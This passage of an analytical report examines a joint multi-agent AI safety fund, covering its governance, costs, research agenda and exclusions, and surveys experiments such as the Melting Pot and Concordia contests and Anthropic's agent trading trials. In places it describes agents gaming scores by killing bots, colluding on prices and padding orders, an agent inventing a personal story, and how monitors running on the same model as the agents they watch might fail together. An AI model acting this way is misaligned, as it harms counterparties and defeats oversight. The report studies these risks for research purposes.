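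Google DeepMind can help with the forecast because it knows its own research plans. It could warn the other partners that a proposed study would duplicate work already under way. But it could also give that warning to discourage a study it didn't want outsiders to do, and the partners would have trouble checking it. This is one reason it would be useful to know how the funders make their decisions.

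### Who decides

The partners supporting the call consider the applications jointly. They have not publicly named the reviewers, said how many there are, or explained who has the final say if the partners disagree. They have also published no rules for this call on when someone with a conflict of interest must step out of a decision.

Each partner may well have internal rules on conflicts of interest. Funders often keep reviewers anonymous to protect them from pressure by disappointed applicants, but the partners could publish the rules reviewers follow without naming the reviewers. Recusal matters because the field is small and funders often deal with the same researchers. The Institute for Decentralized AI, for instance, already has funding from both ARIA and the AI Safety Fund. If it applied to the joint fund, ARIA would be judging one of its own grantees. If another team proposed to attack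 A2A, Google DeepMind staff would be judging a test of their parent company's technology. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone would recuse themselves in either case.

Schmidt Sciences handles thousands of proposals a year and reserves the right to use AI tools to analyse and evaluate them. The tools must not use the proposals to train external models or share them outside its authorised processes. Schmidt Sciences does not specify how much weight a reviewer may give to a tool's assessment.

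The partners have also kept their individual contributions private. According to the call, successful applicants will receive their money from "the specific party or parties funding your project". This suggests that the partners at least partly divide the chosen projects among themselves, with each paying for its own, so the "$10 million fund" may not be a single pot.

If the partners pooled their money and each had a veto, Google DeepMind could stop the purchasing study alone. If each partner chose separately, ARIA or another partner could still fund the study over Google DeepMind's objection. Separate decisions better protect research that one partner dislikes, but only to the extent that the other partners have their own money in the fund. The others could fund one large project if Google supplied $9 million of the $10 million, and eight if it supplied $2 million.

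### Terms that depend on who pays

If the partners select the purchasing study, its funder or funders may add their own limitations or guidance to the final award documents, provided the team agrees. The team can refuse, but it would probably be giving up $1 million after spending weeks on the proposal. It also could not have compared the funders' terms beforehand, because applicants do not choose their funder.

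An additional term could be harmless, such as a requirement from ARIA that the software work with tools from its own programme. It could also change the research, for example by requiring the team to use one company's models. The partners have not published a list of permitted additions, and no award documents are public, so outsiders cannot yet tell how the partners use this power. Schmidt Sciences usually makes its awards as gifts and by default leaves ownership of inventions with the recipient.

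Schmidt Sciences' rule that indirect costs may not exceed 10% of the awards it funds was public from the start. Harvard University (2013) gives space, utilities, libraries, security and grant administration as examples of indirect costs. Because applicants did not know who would fund them, it was sensible to budget for the strictest funder. One partner's rule can therefore affect nearly everyone who applies. Albany, for example, told its researchers that indirect costs could not exceed 10%, without mentioning that the limit applied only to projects funded by Schmidt Sciences.

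### What the 10% cap costs a university

The fund caps indirect costs at 10% of the whole award, whereas universities usually express their indirect-cost rate as a percentage of direct costs, the money spent on the research itself. A $1 million award can therefore include up to $100,000 for overheads. With the other $900,000 going to direct costs, the equivalent rate on direct costs is about 11.1%.

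Suppose the purchasing team's university normally charges 55% of direct costs. It would expect 0.55 × $900,000 = $495,000 on $900,000 of research. The award supplies $100,000 of that, leaving a gap of $395,000. The project costs $1,395,000 by the university's accounting.

How the cap is defined also makes a small difference. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* also limits universities' indirect costs to 10%, but that is 10% of direct costs. The table compares both caps with an award that lets the university take its full 55%.

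| Rule for a $1 million award | Left for research | Overheads the funder pays | Overheads at the university's 55% rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the whole award | $900,000 | $100,000 | $495,000 | $395,000 |
| 10% of direct costs | $909,091 | $90,909 | $500,000 | $409,091 |
| Full 55% of direct costs | $645,161 | $354,839 | $354,839 | $0 |

The university has to cover the gap from other income, such as tuition fees, endowment or its general budget. *Indirect Costs*, a policy page of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes staffing and infrastructure as costs that the faculty and the engineering school largely carry themselves, so they require some reimbursement even when a gift pays for the research. According to the call's FAQ, an award can cover the entire cost of a project and no co-funding is necessary, but a finance office at a university with a 55% indirect cost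 rate would still see a shortfall.

The example may overstate the burden. US universities generally leave some direct costs, such as large equipment, out of the calculation. If $200,000 of the team's $900,000 went to excluded items, the university would expect $385,000 in overheads and the gap would fall to $285,000. The fund also allows teams to charge allocated staff salaries directly, which moves some administrative costs out of the capped portion. The 55% rate is also an average across all the university's work. One more project in an existing building, with most of its computing in the cloud, may add much less than that to the university's bills.

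The cap is attractive to the team because it leaves about $255,000 more of a $1 million award for research than the full rate would, but it favours institutions that can afford to subsidise their researchers. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, from the National Education Association, a US teachers' union, reports that rates vary widely, with some above 60%, and describes universities as the second-largest funder of academic research, after the federal government. The cap also applies to a joint project as a whole, so two universities sharing a $1 million award would have to share the $100,000 too.

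Universities could in effect be among the fund's larger contributors. If Schmidt Sciences' cap applied to all $10 million and every recipient had a full rate of 55%, their combined gap would be $3.95 million. The real figure will be lower, since some recipients will have lower rates and other partners may pay more, but it could still exceed what some of the named partners contribute.

### Getting the second year's money

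Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time, so a two-year award does not guarantee the second year's money. If Schmidt Sciences split the purchasing team's award evenly, the team would receive $500,000 at the start. The team would then submit a narrative and financial report, and Schmidt Sciences would compare its progress with the goals in its proposal before deciding whether to pay the other $500,000.

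Since no project lasts longer than two years, there should be only one such decision, and a one-year project would face none. That limits the funder's hold over a team, but a two-year project could still lose half its budget. With only a year of money secured, the university might offer the postdoctoral researcher a one-year contract, which could put off good candidates. Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years in advance for essential posts if the university can show that law or its own policy requires this. A lead researcher's preference for a longer contract does not seem to be enough.

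The funding terms became slightly less reassuring during 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written in February for a general AI safety programme, says later years of funding "are anticipated" if the science goes well. The joint call says they "may be awarded", depending on progress "among other factors". The new wording may reflect only legal caution, since the February document also said that later payments were not assured, but it gives the funder more freedom to stop paying for a reason unrelated to the quality of the work.

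Paying yearly lets a funder redirect money when a project goes out of date, which can happen within months to a simulated market built around one generation of agents. But progress can be hard to judge. If the purchasing team found after a year that agents rarely pad their orders, that would be a useful result, though a reviewer might see little reason to pay for a second year. Teams that anticipate this could promise safe, easily completed milestones instead of risky experiments. They also can't count on extra time, because Schmidt Sciences considers extensions without extra money case by case. The partners have not stated whether ARIA, CAIF or Google would also pay by the year.

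### Awards so far

As of 5 December 2026, the partners did not appear to have announced any awards. They had expected to notify applicants of final decisions and name the recipients in autumn, so some teams may already know their results privately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* includes the fund's launch but no results among posts dated up to 9 September 2026, which was too early to expect any. The projects ARIA has announced under Scaling Trust belong to its own programme, not to the joint fund.

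The fund's announcement could follow either of two earlier approaches to listing grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes the recipient, amount and dates of its own grants, such as £166,370 to the University of Oxford for 2021–2023. The AI Safety Fund names its grantees and their projects but doesn't give individual sums. If the joint fund followed the foundation's practice and also named the body paying for each project, readers could add up how much each partner had committed. They couldn't do this from a list like the AI Safety Fund's.

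## What does the fund ask researchers to study, and what does it exclude?

The fund supports technical research on populations of AI agents that nobody controls as a whole. Researchers could propose work in four areas: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight of agent populations. The funders exclude most work on single agents, on AI that helps people cooperate, and on unequal access to powerful agents. They also exclude experiments in simple games that have no clear route to realistic agents.

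### The four areas

The purchasing agents that can pad their orders for a scarce component raise a question in each area.

A testbed is a controlled environment where agents interact and researchers measure and compare their behaviour. Google DeepMind's examples are virtual marketplaces and workflows spanning several organisations. The funders emphasise this area most because researchers need realistic environments to test ideas from the other three. Researchers might study whether agents that order more than they need in a simulated market also do so in real purchasing. The funders want each testbed to come with an explanation of when its results should be trusted. They also want it to include a realistic number of agents running on the most capable current models, with memory, tools and budgets, and to let other teams repeat the experiment.

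Spending on one of these aims leaves less for the others. Suppose each decision by a frontier agent costs 20 cents. A market of 100 agents making 200 decisions each then costs $4,000 to run once. Testing ten versions of the market 30 times each would cost $1.2 million, more than the fund's largest award. The funders therefore also invite research on distillation, which here means training smaller models to imitate frontier agents. Smaller models at one-fiftieth of the price could run the same tests for $24,000, if they behaved enough like the frontier agents.

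The science of agent networks is about how the traits of individual agents combine into the behaviour of a group. Researchers might study how many agents must pad before nearly all of them do, and the answer can depend on tiny differences. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, one of 100 agents pads regardless, another pads once it sees one agent padding, another once it sees two, and so on up to an agent that waits for 99. All 100 end up padding. But if the agent that was waiting for one padder waits for two instead, only the first agent pads. The funders want ways to predict such sudden shifts, and to detect groups with abilities or apparent goals that their members lack.

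Agent infrastructure has to account for how easily agents can be copied. Suppliers could deter padded orders by refusing agents with a bad record, but an owner might delete such an agent and launch an identical copy under a new name. Researchers could study how to make the record follow the owner without exposing the owner's business to competitors. Software agents also allow some remedies that people lack. For example, an agent could make its promise to order honestly more believable by handing the order to a simple sub-agent whose code the supplier can inspect.

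Oversight means detecting harmful behaviour in agents already in use, tracing it to its source and limiting the damage. An investigator might have to work out which agents caused a shortage using only some of the companies' records, since rivals are unlikely to share everything. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners therefore ask for methods that work with partial information and, ideally, preserve privacy. They also want research on ways to intervene, such as limiting how quickly agents can act.

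### Google DeepMind's patchwork argument

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the most speculative of the three documents that inspired the call. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release.

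Their argument starts from the uneven skills of current agents. Specialised agents are cheaper than a frontier model for many tasks, so businesses have reason to use many kinds. Shared protocols let these agents find and delegate work to one another. To produce a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assembles the result. If such combinations covered enough kinds of task, the network would amount to AGI. It might emerge at no clear moment, and developers would not detect it by testing a single model.

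Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. For example, an agent might have to post a bond before taking on a risky job and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Operators would check what passed between the market and the outside world. The proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and how open they are to the human economy. The default path is a fully open economy that nobody designed, in which agents would take part in the human economy.

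The patchwork argument depends partly on how capable single agents become. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not handle software tasks that would take a person three hours. The best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one agent can do most of the work, a patchwork is less necessary for reaching AGI, although the cost argument still applies.

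The proposed safeguards depend on their four layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer missed 10% of dangerous events independently, all four would miss only 0.01%. But if the same trick defeated every layer, they would still miss 10%. That could happen if the monitors and the AI overseer ran on the same model as the agents they were watching. Tomašev and colleagues think a network may still be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because overseers can regulate its interactions from outside. They also warn that anyone who took control of the market's central infrastructure could disable its protections or turn them into weapons.

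### ARIA's contracts and CAIF's risks

In ARIA's programme thesis *Scaling Trust* (2026), Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco describe an opportunity to reduce the effort people put into finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Two pence worth of pollution doesn't justify drafting a contract, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or lets residents breathe the fumes. If negotiating took little enough effort, a delivery vehicle's agent could pay the residents' agents a small fee to pass.

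Obadia and Greco say agents need to be aligned with their users, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with others. AI companies are working on alignment and intelligence, so ARIA concentrates on coordination. It believes it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, because people need less trust in an agent if a protocol makes its promises impossible to break. For instance, a borrower could share a financial history with a lender and receive proof that the lender's agent had deleted it afterwards. ARIA wants to use advanced cryptography, which is still impractical for many purposes, and secure hardware, which is practical now but offers weaker guarantees.

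However, a protocol can also enforce a bad contract. A misaligned agent might bind its owner to terms the owner never wanted, and two sellers could use the same tools to enforce a price-fixing deal. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may help unaligned agents or malicious people collude.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, CAIF's contribution, relates most directly to the fund's title. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disasters together. Besides their three classes of failure, they identify seven factors that make failure more likely, including private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making believable promises. Like the fund, they leave out risks that arise in essentially the same way with one agent. They also say little about the benefits of multi-agent systems.

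The three documents would lead to different responses to padded orders. Tomašev and colleagues would put the purchasing agents in a market whose operator could see their transactions and penalise harmful behaviour. ARIA would look for a way for each manufacturer to prove that it had ordered only what it needed, without revealing its production plans. Hammond and colleagues would study how often agents pad orders and what makes padding worse, then develop a remedy.

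The main disagreement is about central control. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers who can halt trading and a central directory of agents. ARIA wants agents to make contracts without intermediaries, partly so that no platform can see everything. That privacy could make collusion harder for an overseer to detect. The research agenda allows for both approaches, with projects on emergency halts and on commitments that need no third party to enforce them.

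### What the funders leave out

The funders give three general reasons for their exclusions: other programmes cover the work, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. They don't match a reason to every topic, so some of the reasons below are inferences from their wording.

| Excluded work | Reason | Related work that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
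| Safety of single agents, including defences against malicious web pages | It concerns individual agents, and other programmes fund it | How an attack spreads from one agent to others |
| Making agents more capable | Safety is a secondary aim | Measuring dangerous abilities that emerge in groups |
| Making an agent more cooperative and testing it only alone or in a pair | The test does not reach the whole system | Testing the same training in a large population |
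| Remedies that need one overseer in charge of every agent | Multi-principal settings have no such overseer | Oversight with limited access and authority |
| AI that helps people cooperate | The safety of multi-agent AI is not its main aim | Safety of agents that negotiate for different people |
| Unequal access to agents and concentration of power | The funders consider it a separate research agenda | Groups of agents that accumulate resources |
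| Purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work | It has no technical element or route to one | Theory that researchers can apply to real agents |
| Toy systems, such as repeated matrix games | Results may not hold for realistic agents | Simple games with a credible way to extend the results |
| Standard identity or reputation systems applied unchanged | They ignore how agents differ from people | Systems designed for agents that owners can copy |

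Commercial product development is also out, for the public-good reasons behind the philanthropic-fit criterion.

Some of these boundaries will be hard to apply. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose has an operator who doesn't set the agents' goals but can stop all of them. A reviewer could see the market as a shared institution, which would be in scope, or see its operator as the sort of overseer that the funders exclude.

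Researchers can seek funding for some of the excluded topics through other calls. Schmidt Sciences has a separate call that covers misalignment in single frontier systems. Applicants working on AI that helps people cooperate could try Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* call, which includes tools for collective deliberation and decision-making.

The joint fund covers only part of cooperative AI because it excludes work on human cooperation. This is still a marked change for the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose 2025 grant call included a research area for such work. The foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* describes that area, in which it wanted tools for negotiation and collective decision-making on problems such as climate change and armed conflict.

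Unequal access is a more surprising omission, because all three documents behind the call discuss it or the related problem of concentrated power. Hammond and colleagues worry that people with stronger or more numerous agents could exploit everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of power and computing. ARIA warns that the new capabilities will worsen inequality unless everyone can use them. Under the call, a study of purchasing agents that jointly corner the supply of a component might qualify, but a project to give small manufacturers agents as good as their larger rivals' probably would not.

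A large AI company has an obvious reason to want unequal access left out of the call. But a charity and a public agency also signed the call, and no public record shows who proposed the exclusion. The fund can also support only a few large projects, which is a practical reason for a narrow agenda. The exclusion matters more if other funders also leave unequal access to someone else.

### Differential progress

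The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has its own long-standing principle of "differential progress", under which it favours research that advances broadly beneficial skills more than skills that are also useful for harm. This matters because the skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. An agent that understands what others want can find a better deal or manipulate them, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

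Suppose one project helps a purchasing agent infer the lowest price a supplier will accept, while another lets the agent prove that the buyer it represents can pay. Either could help the two sides reach a deal, but the first also helps the buyer push the supplier's price down, so the principle of differential progress favours the second. In practice, such effects are hard to predict. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a seminar on the principle's motivation and measurement, listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). The foundation has also treated the principle's feasibility as an open question. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, from its 2025 grant call, it invites research on how far beneficial skills can be developed separately from harmful ones.

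The beginner's guide *Cooperative AI*, posted on the EA Forum, argues that cooperative AI researchers can do more good by studying dual-use skills and steering their use than by avoiding the subject, because developers outside the field are building these skills anyway. This is a good reason for a charity worried about such skills to fund research that measures existing ones. It is a weaker reason to fund the invention of better ones, since a new method could give agents a harmful ability sooner.

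The joint fund instead excludes any project whose main contribution is a system that performs better at a task, however the applicants describe it. This includes work on general cooperative skills unless it has a clear safety motivation, so the funders could reject a project that a differential progress test would allow. Their rule is probably easier to apply, but it gives less weight to side effects. A project with a sincere safety aim could pass even if its method also helped agents make threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, also from 2025, rules out work whose contribution to such risks outweighs its benefits. The joint fund's eight published criteria include no equivalent, although a reviewer could consider misuse under potential impact.

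### Which earlier grants might not qualify

Judging from their short descriptions, about half of the twelve grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in December 2024 would have trouble qualifying for the fund. The exclusion of toy systems would affect the most grants. It could rule out the University College London project on agents that steer how their opponents learn, and a $140,000 Harvard project in which one agent commits to a strategy that encourages others to cooperate. Spontaneous cooperation, the topic of a €172,000 University of Bonn project, belongs in the science of agent networks, but the project could be excluded because it studies learning agents in public-good games. The foundation's 2023 contest, which cost $134,175 and attracted 672 submissions, would have the same problem. Its environment, Melting Pot, is for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial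 and error, not for frontier models with tools and memory.

Two other grants have a different focus from the fund's. Harvard received $233,264 to study how one AI system could act on the preferences of a group of people, so the work may involve only one agent. In Stanford's project, people judge whether simulated agents helped or hindered one another, so the main subject is human judgement.

The University of Washington's research on norms among language-model agents, which uses GovSim, is probably the closest fit, though even that team might need to add tools and a more realistic setting. A $347,424 University of Michigan project on measuring cooperation between competing agents also looks close, at least in the part that covers language models.

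Most of the earlier research began before companies sold capable agents, so it would be unfair to treat this as a verdict on that work. The foundation's standards were also changing. In 2025 it still accepted reinforcement-learning experiments, but asked applicants to explain why their results should apply to more advanced agents.

The fund's exclusions do not apply to CAIF's other grants. But the last general research call on the foundation's website closed in January 2025, so a theorist who missed it may have found the joint fund open instead. The fund's narrower agenda would do more damage if CAIF's own programme stayed closed than if it reopened alongside the fund.

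### Whether to strengthen A2A or replace it

The funders would rather strengthen existing protocols than replace them, and Google's A2A is the only protocol they name when they introduce the infrastructure area. A critic could reasonably worry that a charitable programme will improve Google's technology for free and make it harder for a safer rival protocol to compete.

However, Google no longer owns A2A, having donated it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, announced that the protocol was moving to it (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Before the move, the Agent2Agent project's technical steering committee had eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and five other companies. Google alone could not outvote its competitors, but independent safety researchers had no vote on whether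 to act on their findings.

The funders favour work on existing protocols because of network effects, which make a protocol more useful as more organisations adopt it. More than 150 organisations back A2A. If 150 of them used it, they would form 11,175 possible pairs. A safer protocol with 15 users would connect only 105, so a company would have little reason to switch first. IBM's rival protocol fits this pattern, as it merged into A2A in August 2025, four months after A2A launched.

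The calculation probably overestimates lock-in, since organizations can back a protocol without using it and software can translate between protocols. Much of the evidence of adoption also comes from the bodies that host A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* describes A2A as moving beyond early adoption, which the foundation, as a host, has an interest in reporting. A2A had no stable specification until March 2026. If lock-in grows with every new user, a bad design would be easier to replace now than in five years.

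The main question is whether A2A's weaknesses can be repaired. The March version added signatures that let an agent verify the identity behind another agent's description of itself, and a way for agents to negotiate which version to use. Companies can adopt improvements like these without all changing protocol at once. A flaw in the basic design might instead require a new protocol, and a good stress test could provide the evidence for replacing A2A.

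The funders do not list new protocols among their exclusions, and one of them, ARIA, funds new infrastructure separately through its *Scaling Trust* programme. Together, the partners' programmes don't simply entrench A2A. The objection that they do would be stronger if every infrastructure award went to A2A, or if the funders rejected well-designed studies that might show that A2A cannot be fixed.

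### Dependence on the companies under study

The requirement for frontier-model agents also makes researchers depend on a few companies, which control most of the models they would want to test. These companies can change a model's price, restrict access to it or retire it halfway through a two-year project, after which nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. Researchers who rely on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. The published call does not offer free model access. Grantees can spend their awards on computing, which the Cooperative AI Foundation says earlier grantees did, so some of the fund's money could return to AI companies as payment for using their models.

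A strong reason for the requirement is that the funders want results that hold outside simple games. In the payoff table for padded orders, an agent has two choices and knows the result of each. A real purchasing agent could also misread an invoice, remember an old shortage or persuade the supplier to change the terms. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, researchers who tested only the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have missed almost the whole gap between teams and single agents that appeared with Mythos Preview.

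But more capable models did not have larger gaps on every task, so a result from one frontier model may not hold for the next task, let alone the next model. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warned applicants that it considered research less likely to be relevant if it depended heavily on features of existing systems that would soon change, or on theories with very restrictive assumptions. Requiring frontier models helps with restrictive assumptions but makes a study more likely to go out of date.

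Distilled models could reduce the dependence, since a team could keep and rerun its own copy, but they would need to be very accurate. If a distilled model made the same decision as the frontier agent 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, a market of 100 distilled models would match every decision in a round only about 37% of the time. Many of those errors might be harmless, but in a population like the one in the padding example, a single different decision could change the outcome for everyone. Researchers would therefore still need some runs with the original models to check the distilled ones.

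Using several companies' models would also help, because no single company could then end the project by withdrawing access. A study of agents with different principals has good reason to do this anyway. Researchers would be even more independent with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. The funders have not defined "frontier model", so applicants had to judge whether an open-weight model would count.

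## What have companies and outside researchers built and found together?

Companies and outside researchers have jointly run two large contests and several experiments in which AI agents bargain, write software or share resources. Many of their findings concern how agents fail in groups, and some reflect badly on the company that paid for the work. Outside involvement ranged from hundreds of entrants in the contests to one author on Microsoft's simulated market and none on Anthropic's trading experiment.

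### The Melting Pot contest

Google DeepMind and MIT helped organise the contest that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023). It used Melting Pot, a set of simple video-game worlds that Google DeepMind built to test groups of agents. Google DeepMind and the foundation sponsored $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing for under-represented groups and teams that could not afford their own. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, as Trivedi, Khan and colleagues reported in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024).

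Each team supplied a group of agents for each of four worlds. In Clean Up, for example, seven players collect rewards that stop appearing unless some of them clean instead. The organisers then placed a team's agents among bots they had never encountered. The team's agents outnumbered the unfamiliar bots in some tests, but in others they were the minority and had to adapt to the group.

The score was the average reward of the team's own agents, rescaled against earlier systems:

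score = (team's reward − worst baseline's reward) / (best baseline's reward − worst baseline's reward)

According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries, a score above 1 beats the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst one. If the worst baseline collected 20 and the best collected 100, a team whose agents collected 110 would score 1.125. Twenty-three teams entered the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios whose code they had not seen. Eight teams scored above 1.

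The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world instead of training its agents. The rules let the agents distinguish one another from the bots, avoid attacks and find the shortest route to a goal. This worked partly because the worlds were simple enough for a person to understand, and partly because the score did not depend on what happened to the bots.

Suppose two of a team's agents share a field with one bot and each of the three collects 10. The team scores 10 before rescaling. If the two agents kill the bot and then collect 14 each, the team scores 14, even though the total collected falls from 30 to 28. Trivedi and colleagues saw similar behavior in a video, in which two agents killed the only bot present and divided its territory. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off, and the problem was worst among those using hand-written rules.

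The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals while also promoting social welfare. They had expected that trained agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and bots, and had not planned for hand-written agents. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should also have measured the effect on the bots. They would also have ranked teams world by world, since the top two did very well in a few worlds and poorly in the rest. The contest gave Google DeepMind an inexpensive and thorough test of its own benchmark, and its staff were among those who published the flaws.

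### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 with language models. Researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London took part, and Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship gave contestants $33,000 in computing support, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2024). Google DeepMind also supplied the contest's software, Concordia, in which a language model acts as a game master, describing events to the agents and deciding what their actions achieve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) compares this to tabletop role-playing games.

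All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the code around it, which could give an agent a memory, do calculations or impose rules on its decisions. Using one model kept richer teams from buying an advantage. The choice of Gemma 2 suited the co-sponsor, and the organisers' stated reason for it was that Gemma 2 performed best for its cost when they compared it with Llama and Mistral models.

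*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings. Agents chose which pub to visit with friends, haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. The designers built most scenarios so that an agent did well for itself only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), the average agent scored 0.426. Agents did noticeably worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

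The organisers used the Elo system from chess to rank the 25 final entries and a baseline called the rational agent. An entry rated *D* points above another should beat it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). Fifteen entries finished above the baseline's 1,477 points, but the lowest of them, with 1,480, should beat it only about 50.4% of the time, and the top entry, with 1,588, only about 65%. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five entries were clearly better than the baseline. Most of the others were about as good as the baseline or worse.

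The five highest-ranked entries and the baseline then played one another. The entry that had ranked fourth in the first stage won, and the one that had ranked first came last, below the baseline. Cooperating well with the organisers' characters evidently took a different skill from cooperating with other strong entries.

Smith and colleagues also warn that several entrants' scores fell sharply between the practice and final scenarios, perhaps because the entrants had fitted their agents too closely to the practice ones. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce relevant output. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, though the method of testing agents with unfamiliar partners is still useful.

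The finalists had to show the organisers their source code, so Google DeepMind's staff on the organising team could study 25 agent designs built on the company's software. Smith and colleagues later released the agents' code so that other researchers could study the designs too.

### Contests that reward spite

Ranking contest entrants can also encourage them to harm each other, as Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, posted in July 2026. Suppose one entrant averages 50 points and its rival averages 52. If the first can give up 1 point to lower the rival's score by 5, it wins 49 to 47, although both did worse. An entrant who cared only about their own score would not make that trade.

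Oesterheld's solution is to split the entries into two groups at random. Entries in group A play only those in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. An entry then gains nothing by hurting an opponent, because the two are not competing for a place in the same ranking.

Under this design, each of 40 entries would meet 20 opponents instead of 39, which would make the random error in its average score about 40% larger. Spiteful play could also return if outsiders ran their own all-against-all ranking and enough people paid attention to it. Oesterheld therefore considers having organisers publish less about the strategies' scores. That would conflict with Concordia's practice of releasing the agents' code, which lets others check the results.

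The split would not have prevented the killings in Melting Pot. Teams' agents there played only with the organisers' bots, never with rival teams' agents, and the attacks raised the attackers' own rewards. Preventing them would require a score that counts the victim's losses. Concordia's last stage is closer to Oesterheld's case, because the organisers ranked agents against the same agents they had played. But splitting six finalists would leave each with three opponents, too few for a reliable result.

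### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* is mainly Microsoft's work rather than a university partnership. Twenty-three of its 24 authors were at the company, and the other, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, is listed as an adviser.

In the simulation, a customer might want a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and messages several restaurants' agents, which reply with questions, answers or a priced proposal. The customer's agent then accepts a proposal and pays. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, so they know what each customer values and can calculate the value of the best available deal. They can't do this in a real market, where people's preferences are mostly hidden. But invented customers may be easier or harder to serve than real ones.

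In *Magentic Marketplace*, the most capable models came close to the best possible outcome for customers and businesses together when given ideal search results. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A restaurant in this market would therefore do better to speed up its agent than to improve its food or cut its prices. If all restaurants did so, they would bear the cost and customers would gain almost nothing.

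Such findings are useful to Microsoft, which sells agents and runs Bing, an example the researchers give of a two-sided market. The company released the software for anyone to use, so a competitor or critic can rerun the market with other agents. The researchers wanted every agent to be able to find and contact every other, to prevent closed "walled gardens". That design choice is contestable because it arguably suits a company without a dominant shopping site, and a team at a large online retailer might have built a different market.

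### Anthropic's trading trials

Anthropic has tested agents on sales of real goods. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude, Anthropic's model, manage a small business from Anthropic's office. In the later Project Deal, agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, with one agent acting for the buyer and another for the seller in every sale.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants actually exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions. Since the same people offered the same items each time, the researchers could see what happened to an item when only the model changed. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and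 $65 when Opus did.

Opus's average advantage as a seller was about 22% of the $12 median price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect on the price once the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices aggressive sellers had set. The choice of model mattered more than the owner's instructions. These results are direct evidence about unequal access to agents, a topic the $10 million joint fund excludes.

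It is less certain that people did not notice when they had a weaker agent. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred those from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. If people had no preference, at least 17 of 28 would choose Opus about 17% of the time. The rankings therefore do not show that people noticed, but a modest preference could easily go undetected in a group this small. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people did not notice, because they were almost identical for the two models (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale).

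The participants were colleagues who volunteered and received $100 each to spend, and Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake might try to trick one another's agents. The agents also had little information about their owners after interviews of under ten minutes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and another made up a story about having just moved house.

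Anthropic also learned about demand for such a service, since 46% of participants said they would pay for it. Because Anthropic sells both models, it loses little by reporting that customers get worse deals with the smaller one.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

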